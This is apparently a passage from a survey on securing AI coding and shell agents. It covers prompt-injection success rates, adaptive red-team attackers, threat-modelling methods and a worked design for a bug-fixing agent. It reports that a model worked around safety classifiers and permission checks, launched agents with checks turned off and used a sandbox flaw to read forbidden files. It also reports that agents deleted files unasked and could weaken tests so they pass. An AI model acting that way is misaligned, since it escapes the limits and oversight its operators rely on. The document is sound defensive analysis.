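To settle the dispute, organisations would have to record serious losses per thousand tasks at each level of access, both for agents whose potential damage is limited and for engineers doing the same work. If the agents caused serious losses no more often than the engineers, organisations that could build the same limits would find it hard to justify restricting agents to low-risk tasks. If serious losses continued despite the limits, the agencies would be right to favour that restriction. Anthropic could collect these figures from its own developers, but its article gives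 no count of outages.

### General-purpose or narrow agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted in 2025 that developers could secure general-purpose agents while both the agents and their defences relied on the language models of the time. They recommended giving priority to agents built for particular applications. The developer of such an agent can list everything it needs to do and identify where untrusted text enters.

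Later results seem to challenge this view. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) tests both models with and without added safeguards. On a set of 110 browser scenarios, attackers succeeded in 2.09% of attempts against Opus 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1 without added safeguards. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded against either model. In these tests, auto mode combined its usual classifier with probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

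This result is impressive, but it is weaker than the guarantee Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had in mind, because the safeguards are trained models too. Each model faced 1,100 attempts, and even if every attempt was independent, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Professional attackers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

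Flowsh is a more serious challenge to the recommendation, because ordinary software enforces its guarantee while a general-purpose agent chooses commands freely. This is consistent with what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote, since the defence does not depend on a language model. But it means a developer can sometimes have a firm guarantee without building a narrow agent. Large losses of usefulness occurred mainly when a task combined private data with strangers' text.

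What an agent can access at one time may therefore matter more than how many jobs it can do. A company could use the same coding agent to investigate strangers' bug reports in one session, without access to private files, and to edit confidential code in another, without access to the web.

Narrow agents still limit the damage from mistakes when nobody is attacking. If the law professor had used a tool that could only change page numbers, a mistake could have produced wrong page numbers but not a missing syllabus. But a company with 30 narrow agents has to maintain 30 sets of permissions and a lot of custom code, and Anthropic found that custom code was the weakest part of its own systems.

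A fair test would give a general-purpose agent and a collection of narrow ones the same tasks, including some that involve both private data and text from strangers. It would use the same worst-case assumption about injections as the Flowsh tests. If the general-purpose agent stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as the narrow ones, there would be little security reason to build narrow agents. If it had to give up many more tasks to stay safe, the 2025 recommendation would still be sound.

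### What attack success rates measure

Red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, are the main evidence that newer models need fewer outside limits. On one such benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic put the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1%. If each attempt has the same independent probability of success, p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

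1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 100, this gives 9.5%. The measured rate after 100 adaptive attempts was lower, at 5–6%, but rounding could explain the difference. A true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would round to 0.1% and give 4.9% after 100 attempts.

The table shows the same comparison for other models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 and the Fable models from Anthropic's system card. Gray Swan changed its benchmarks over this period, so only the last three rows are directly comparable.

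| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

Rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5. Almost every attempt probably failed in some scenarios, while attempts succeeded quickly in others, so a setup can be much more vulnerable than the average suggests. Developers usually do not know which kind of scenario their own agent resembles.

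Even a low injection success rate matters for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text. Suppose it receives two bug reports containing injected instructions each day, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.999⁷³⁰, or about 52%.

Scores can also get worse when the model has not changed. The Decoder reported an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The later system card gives 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

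Attackers who adapt to their target make a larger difference. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from 40 coding scenarios and then makes 200 attempts on each of them. In 2026, Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
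|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of attempts by the earlier attacker and fewer than 10% by the stronger one. Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the exact scenarios used, whereas real attackers rarely know the target so well and risk detection if they keep trying. Attacks therefore probably succeed much more often in the test than they would against a typical developer. But the results show that a good score can reflect a weak attacker, and that more capable models are not always more resistant, since Sonnet 5, from a smaller and cheaper line of models than Opus 5, did better against both attackers.

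The system card also contains evidence in favour of newer models. When a safety classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier may have kept the most dangerous requests away from Fable 5.1. A test of Fable 5.1 alone against an attacker trained on it would give clearer evidence.

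Earlier results suggest caution about any score of zero. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that attacks often succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. For the later Opus 4.8, it reported that attacks by Shade had a success rate of 7.03% in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards.

### Failures that do not come from injected text

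Resistance to injected text does not help when the harmful request comes from a trusted user. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the researcher's message to the employee and the prompt that came with it both looked like an ordinary request for help from a colleague. The agent disclosed private data in 24 of 25 runs, but every run used that one prompt, so the result does not show how often such deceptions work. Anthropic believes a human contractor with the same instructions would also have disclosed the data.

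A more suspicious model might have refused, but it would also refuse some legitimate requests to handle credentials. When staff discussed the prompt in a company chat channel, someone noticed that some internal agents read the channel, so the prompt could reach them as untrusted input. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

Newer models are not consistently better in this respect. Anthropic found in tests that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, is more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. But Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

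Anthropic also monitored the new model's work inside the company. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very occasionally it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Each time, it was trying to finish the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but that could still mean dozens in a million. An outside tester also saw the model use a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. A capable model may therefore need a better-built sandbox than a weak one, because it is more likely to find the flaws.

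### Benchmarks of unsafe commands

Researchers have begun to measure what agents do with commands as well as what they refuse to discuss. *SABER* (2026) presents a benchmark of 716 tasks set in realistic projects inside Docker containers. It checks for destructive file changes, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised access. It distinguishes agents that stay safe while doing the work from those that refuse too much. It also separates harm caused by malicious material in the project from harm caused by the agent's own choices or its failure to notice a warning. The 13 models tested failed in different ways, so a developer who worries about accidental deletion should not choose a model by its resistance to attacks.

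*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) focuses on harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its instructions. In one example, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands received the same request to tidy a project. Each kept a different set of files, and three of the four deleted `.env.old`, a settings file. Such files can contain passwords that the user has not saved anywhere else. A harness that moved files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them would have made the mistake easy to reverse.

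To test how its models handle harmful requests from users, Anthropic gives them 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones in Claude Code, repeating each ten times. The September 2026 results do not reflect the extra safeguards in its products.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Acceptable requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
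| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

The newest of these models refused about as many malicious requests as its predecessor but failed to refuse roughly one in ten. A harness that relied on the model to refuse would need other limits for those cases.

To show that better models had made outside limits unnecessary, researchers would need to test the same model with and without those limits on honest mistakes, overeager actions, harmful users and injections. Harm would have to be about equal in both conditions, including against attackers who had trained on that model and its safeguards, and remain so as those attackers improved. The 2026 results are far from showing this. A smaller improvement in models could still justify fewer approval requests inside a sandbox.

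## Choosing patterns for a particular agent

Agents still need outside limits even as models improve, so developers have to decide which limits to build in. They start by describing what the agent is for, who will use it, what it reads, and which tools and accounts it has. From this description, they can choose patterns by modeling threats, checking for dangerous combinations of access, ranking the agent's tools by risk, or considering how well its users can judge commands.

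### Modelling threats

STRIDE is the best-known threat-modelling method for ordinary software. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). The developer draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data passing between them, then looks for each kind of threat, especially where data enters a more trusted part.

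This quickly reveals problems in a shell agent. If the agent uses its owner's GitHub login, the records cannot show whether the agent or the owner made a change, which is a repudiation threat. If a downloaded file can alter the agent's settings, an attacker can tamper with them and perhaps gain new permissions.

STRIDE is less helpful when there is no attacker, as when GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders by mistake. The model is also hard to place in the diagram. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that engineers try to build security on a small set of predictable parts, known as the trusted computing base. A model that chooses commands becomes one of those parts, even though the same prompt can produce different outputs. They add that a guard that is right 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. A cautious developer will therefore draw the model as a part an attacker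 may control, and put the firm limits in the software around it.

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, adapts threat modelling to AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem of agents. The developer looks for threats within each layer and threats that spread between layers. This method explicitly covers model behaviour, but the developer of a single coding agent has to work through several layers that contain little that is relevant to that agent.

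Both methods identify threats, but the developer still has to match them to patterns and decide how much usefulness to give up. The case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more helpful with this step. The researchers set some threats aside based on the attacker's position. They trust the leaflets behind a medicine chatbot because the industry is heavily regulated. They also ignore malicious users of an email assistant, who would gain nothing because the assistant has only the access those users already have. But the researchers consider little besides prompt injection, so a developer who followed their method alone might forget to make backups.

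### Checking for dangerous combinations

In June 2025 Willison proposed a much shorter test, the "lethal trifecta". Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker may be able to make it send out private data, so the developer should remove at least one.

Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 real attacks on agents and listed the security principles that each one violated. Most violated secure information flow, the principle that data should reach only the places where it is allowed to go. This suggests that an agent's data flows are a good place to look when choosing patterns.

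The trifecta covers only data theft, however. An agent with no private data and no network connection passes the test, even though an instruction hidden in a file could make it delete its whole workspace. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is broader: within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties. These are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval. Willison objected that untrusted input and the ability to change things can be harmful together even without private data.

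Most shell agents will fail both tests at first. A shell with its owner's permissions can read private files, contact any site and delete data, so the agent has every dangerous property as soon as it opens a stranger's file. The tests are most useful, then, for deciding which capabilities to remove. They would not have prevented the accidents at PocketOS or on the law professor's computer, because neither involved an attacker.

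### Ranking tools and judging users

Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes and Iyer and Babu's risk scores let a harness treat the most harmful tools more strictly. This method does cover mistakes, since an accidental permanent deletion does as much harm as a malicious one. But a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it always gets the highest rank, which doesn't help the developer decide which commands to restrict. Ranking tools separately also misses harmful combinations of tools.

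Developers can solve this by ranking the files a command changes and the sites it contacts, instead of the command's name. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss the same problem in browser agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is of little use because the same click can do many different things. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, instead applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, which show what the agent is doing however it clicked.

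Anthropic first considers what an agent's typical user knows. It could rely on approval steps in Claude Code because the average user is a developer who understands `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Most Claude Cowork users lack this knowledge. Anthropic concludes that when typical users lack the expertise to approve exceptions, administrators should set an absolute boundary that is always on.

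The conclusion is sensible, but expert users do not always pay attention. Claude Code's users accept nearly every request, and an Anthropic employee ran the harmful prompt in the February exercise. The method also does not identify which secrets an agent can reach or who can influence the agent, and it does not cover agents that run with no user present.

### Six questions in order

Each published method deals with what can influence the agent, what the agent can affect, or who could stop it. A developer can combine the methods into six questions, though the resulting list has not been tested as a procedure.

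1. Does the task need a shell? If a few narrow tools would do, the developer can leave it out.
2. Who can write what the agent reads? If outsiders can, the developer has to assume that the agent may follow their instructions.
3. What secrets can the agent reach? The developer should move them outside the sandbox or replace them with narrower credentials.
4. Where can the agent send data? This includes permitted sites, messages and anything the agent publishes.
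5. What can nobody undo? These actions need approval or a credential that forbids them, and the rest need checkpoints or backups.
6. Who can judge an approval request? If nobody can, the harness should block the action.

The order matters because an early answer can remove a later problem. For example, an agent that cannot reach any secrets cannot leak them. The order also puts the firmest protections first. An operating system or remote server can enforce limits on secrets and network access, while approval depends on a person paying attention, so it is best kept for the few risks that remain.

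The second question needs particular care because untrusted text can arrive by unexpected routes, including file names and log entries. Anthropic also counts anything that lasts between sessions as a source, such as an agent's memory, its instruction files and the saved state of scheduled agents. An injection stored there returns every time the agent starts. Sometimes the developer can remove a source. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, a booking assistant finds free times in a calendar but cannot read the event descriptions, where an outsider could have written instructions.

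After the fourth question, the developer can apply Willison's test. If an agent reads strangers' text, can access secrets and can send data out, the developer should remove one of these abilities or split the work into sessions that each lack at least one of them.

The answer to the last question depends on the setting as well as the person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an email takes little effort on a desktop screen but could be much harder through a voice interface. If an agent works overnight, there may be nobody to ask, so risky actions have to wait until morning.

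For each question, the developer should record the answer, the chosen pattern, the rejected alternative and the remaining risk. If the agent later gains a new tool or credential, this record will show which decisions to reconsider.

### Worked example: an agent that fixes reported bugs

Suppose a small company maintains a public software library, and anyone can report a bug in it. The company wants an agent that reads each report, reproduces the bug by running tests and proposes a code change for a maintainer to review. The agent runs unattended on a server.

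The agent needs a shell because it has to build the library and investigate errors that nobody can predict. The company rejects a narrow tool for running the tests because the agent can edit the tests. It chooses a full shell inside a small virtual machine, which the harness deletes after each report. It rejects an operating-system sandbox on a maintainer's laptop because the usual default settings would leave most of the laptop's files readable. A stranger's code could still exploit a flaw in the virtual machine software, so the server should hold nothing else of value.

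Anyone on the internet can write text that the agent reads. A filter that blocked all instructions would also block good bug reports, which contain instructions such as the commands that reproduce the fault. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that whether a piece of text is a harmful injection or a useful change of plan depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task. In their example of a useful change, an agent summarising one issue finds that it depends on another and decides to summarise both. Running a reporter's test command in an empty virtual machine is also part of the job, unlike uploading an access key.

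The company therefore assumes that a report may take full control of the agent, and it limits what the agent can reach. It starts a new session for each report so that a malicious one cannot affect the others, although this means the agent has no shared memory of past bugs. The design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate safest for coding agents has a quarantined model pass on only strictly formatted facts. The company rejects it because the agent would lose the reporter's explanation. A false report can still waste the agent's time or steer it towards a harmful change.

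The agent needs no secrets, because the library's code is public. The harness runs outside the virtual machine and holds the key for the model and the credential for submitting changes. The company rejects the simpler option of putting the whole agent, with a maintainer's GitHub login, in the virtual machine. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, note that when one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the shell, wrapping it in a virtual machine leaves them all inside the same boundary. The remaining risk is a fault in the harness, part of which the company wrote. Anthropic's incidents suggest that such custom code is the part most likely to fail.

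The agent needs packages from the internet to build the library. The company installs them and disconnects the network before the agent reads the report. The company rejects an allowlist that includes `github.com` because the agent could upload files there. Without network access, the agent cannot complete a fix that requires a new package.

The agent's only output is a set of file changes, which the harness submits to one project. These changes can carry code out of the virtual machine, because many projects automatically run their tests on every proposed change, sometimes on machines that hold secrets such as passwords. The company therefore has to run these tests without access to secrets until a maintainer has read the change.

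Nothing inside the virtual machine needs a backup, because the original project is stored elsewhere. But once customers have installed a new version of the library, the company cannot recall it from their computers, so it does not let the agent merge changes. It also decides against having changes merge automatically once the tests pass, since the agent could weaken a test to make it pass. A proposed change could still contain insecure code or import a malicious package. The harness can reduce this risk by highlighting any change to the tests, build scripts or list of packages.

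A maintainer who knows the library can judge a code change, so the company requires one approval for each proposal. It requires none for commands inside the virtual machine, because approving each one would take a lot of attention and prevent very little damage. The company also considers replacing the maintainer with an automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's auto-review stopped 99.3% of artificial injection cases that involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. It stopped 90.2% when the cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers consider most of the misses too minor to block. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer. The company keeps the maintainer because auto-review checks whether an action is safe to run, not whether code is sound. The remaining risk is that the maintainer tires of reviewing,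 which a limit on the number of open proposals would help prevent.

The finished design passes both short tests. The agent has no private data, and it has only two of Meta's three properties, untrusted input and the ability to change things. Willison considered that pair dangerous, and it creates the main remaining risk, which is harmful code in a proposal. A developer who stopped after the Rule of Two might have let the agent merge its own changes.

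The result also differs from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' table, in which only the dual model pattern suits a software engineering agent. Their agent might have access to sensitive data, which it could leak through its changes. The company's agent works only on public code, so the company can let it read reports in full.

### The same agent with production credentials

Suppose the company also runs a paid service that uses the library. It wants the agent to check whether each bug affects customers, so it provides a credential for the live (production) servers. This lets the agent read logs, change the database and restart programs. The agent still needs a shell, but the answers to the other five questions change.

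| Question | Public project only | With the production credential |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a shell? | Yes, to build and test | Yes, but only to build and test |
| Who can write what it reads? | Anyone who reports a bug | Also anyone whose text ends up in the logs |
| What secrets can it reach? | None | Customers' data and the credential itself |
| Where can it send data? | A public proposal, with nothing secret to put in it | The same proposal, which could now reveal customers' data |
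| What can nobody undo? | A released version of the library | Also a data leak, an outage and perhaps a deletion |
| Who can judge a request? | A maintainer | A maintainer for code, an engineer on duty for the live servers |

The change to the fourth answer is easy to overlook because the agent's output looks the same as before. A hidden instruction could make the agent copy customers' data into a public proposal, or the agent could do so while trying to be helpful, by quoting a log entry as evidence. Tighter network rules would not prevent either, since the data would leave through the agent's intended output.

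The company should first ask whether the agent needs this credential. Counting the matching errors may be enough to find out whether a bug affects customers. A tool could take an error code and return the count, using a credential that can only read logs. If that is enough, the company can keep the rest of the original design.

If someone has to examine the actual log entries, the company can divide the work between two agents. The public agent keeps its shell but has no access to the live servers. A second agent reads the logs and reports only to the company's engineers. It receives only a few fixed fields from the bug report, such as a version number and an error code. The quarantined model that the company rejected earlier is now worth adding, because the second agent works with private data.

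Ordinary software has to enforce the format of those fields. Anthropic warns that a system may trust another agent's output more than a raw tool result because it seems to come from inside the system. An injection could also reach the second agent through the logs, but it could not send private data outside the company.

Neither agent's normal credential should let it change the database or restart a program. When one of those actions is needed, the engineer on duty could approve the exact operation, and the harness could obtain a token that expires when the operation finishes. Cowork uses a similar token, which lasts for one session and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. Backups need a separate credential that neither agent can reach.

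The rejected alternative puts the full credential in the first agent's shell and requires approval for each command. It would be quicker to build, but one careless approval could destroy the database, and the maintainers who review code might not know when a restart is safe. Even in the divided design, an engineer could approve the wrong operation or copy customers' data into a public reply.

### OpenAI's persistent agents

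The bug-report agent starts afresh with each report. A persistent agent keeps running, remembers earlier work and takes on new tasks as they arise. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes OpenAI's design for such agents, which combines trusted control-plane services, Codex's sandbox, auto-review, agent identity and observability. A control plane is the software that manages agents and applies rules to them. Observability means keeping records that let people work out what an agent did.

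Much of this resembles the worked example. The company's harness sits outside the virtual machine, as a control plane does, and submits changes with its own credential instead of a maintainer's. OpenAI relies more on an automated reviewer, probably because an agent that works all day would otherwise interrupt people constantly.

None of the six questions covers observability, which is a weakness in the list. The company can delete the bug-report agent's virtual machine after each task, but a persistent agent may keep false information or an injected instruction in its memory from one week to the next. Its developer should also ask who would notice if the agent went wrong, and how they would restore its memory to a safe state.

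The larger difference is how much OpenAI's agents may do. According to *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with "full access to codebases and plugins". One of them, Androidclaw, answers messages in the team's chat channels. RJ Marsan, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, says Androidclaw can trace a fault, publish a fix with video evidence and merge it.

The second question explains part of the difference. Androidclaw's requests come mainly from colleagues, whom the company can identify and hold to account. But the agent also reads logs and code history, which may contain text written by outsiders, and it works with a private codebase. Its safety therefore depends heavily on where it can send data and on what the reviewer stops. Marsan's praise is good evidence that the agent is useful, but the announcement gives no figures on faulty merges or other failures.

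OpenClaw Enterprise is the management software for such agents. OpenAI started it and later donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. Lin describes hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads, along with sandboxing, model-based review and fine-grained permissions. As of late September 2026, the foundation considered it ready for internal pilot projects, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year. A company that adopted it could avoid writing some of its own control software but would still have to decide what each agent may do.

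OpenAI also sells persistent agents, called dots, to the public. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. Users can set rules about what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. A separate computer suits people who cannot judge shell commands, for the reason Anthropic gives for Cowork. The user's rules may add less protection than they seem to, since people in Yan's study who set rules in advance later blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who did not.

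### How people choose in practice

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage data show how people respond to safeguards they did not choose. Trębacz and colleagues found that some Codex users who tired of approval requests gave the agent full access, which removes the sandbox. Others wrote rules that were far too broad. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, which in effect lets the agent run any program it can write. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

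These users understood software and worked at the company that makes the agent, so lack of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. A developer choosing an approval step should consider both whether users can judge the first request and what they will do after the fiftieth.

People seem willing to keep a safeguard that rarely interrupts them. Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. By the end of April 2026, a week after auto-review's release, sessions using it processed most of the text handled by Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI. Some staff may have chosen it because it was new or because the company encouraged it, so this does not prove that they preferred it to full access.

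OpenAI also revises its choices after deployment, using Codex's logs to see which tools staff use, how often the network sandbox blocks a request or prompts for approval, and which settings still need adjusting. A smaller developer could do the same by counting refusals each week. If one harmless destination caused most of them, permitting it might keep users from turning off the sandbox.

None of these figures shows how developers choose between, say, a virtual machine and an approval step, or whether a catalogue helps them choose well. Salerno and colleagues' interviews and survey cover the design of approvals. Beck and Cunningham's trial with five patterns suggests that a short catalogue can help newcomers, but the trial involved one team designing on-screen windows.

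An experiment could test this. Researchers would give developers the same description of an agent, perhaps the bug-report agent, and ask them to specify its tools, permissions, network access and approval steps. They would randomly assign some developers to work unaided and others to use a pattern catalogue, a threat checklist, an AI assistant, or both the assistant and the catalogue. Halfway through, the researchers would tell everyone that the agent was to receive production credentials, to see whether they reconsidered the whole design or only added another approval step.

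The researchers would then build each design and test it on ordinary tasks, tasks that invite mistakes, harmful user requests, and prompt injections by attackers who adapt to the design. They would count serious harms, completed tasks and approval requests. Counting only harms would favour whichever group added the most restrictions, even if its agents completed few tasks.

If 40% of the unaided designs allowed a serious harm and using a catalogue halved that share, the study would need about 80 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five groups, that makes about 400 developers. A smaller first study could compare only unaided developers with those using a catalogue.
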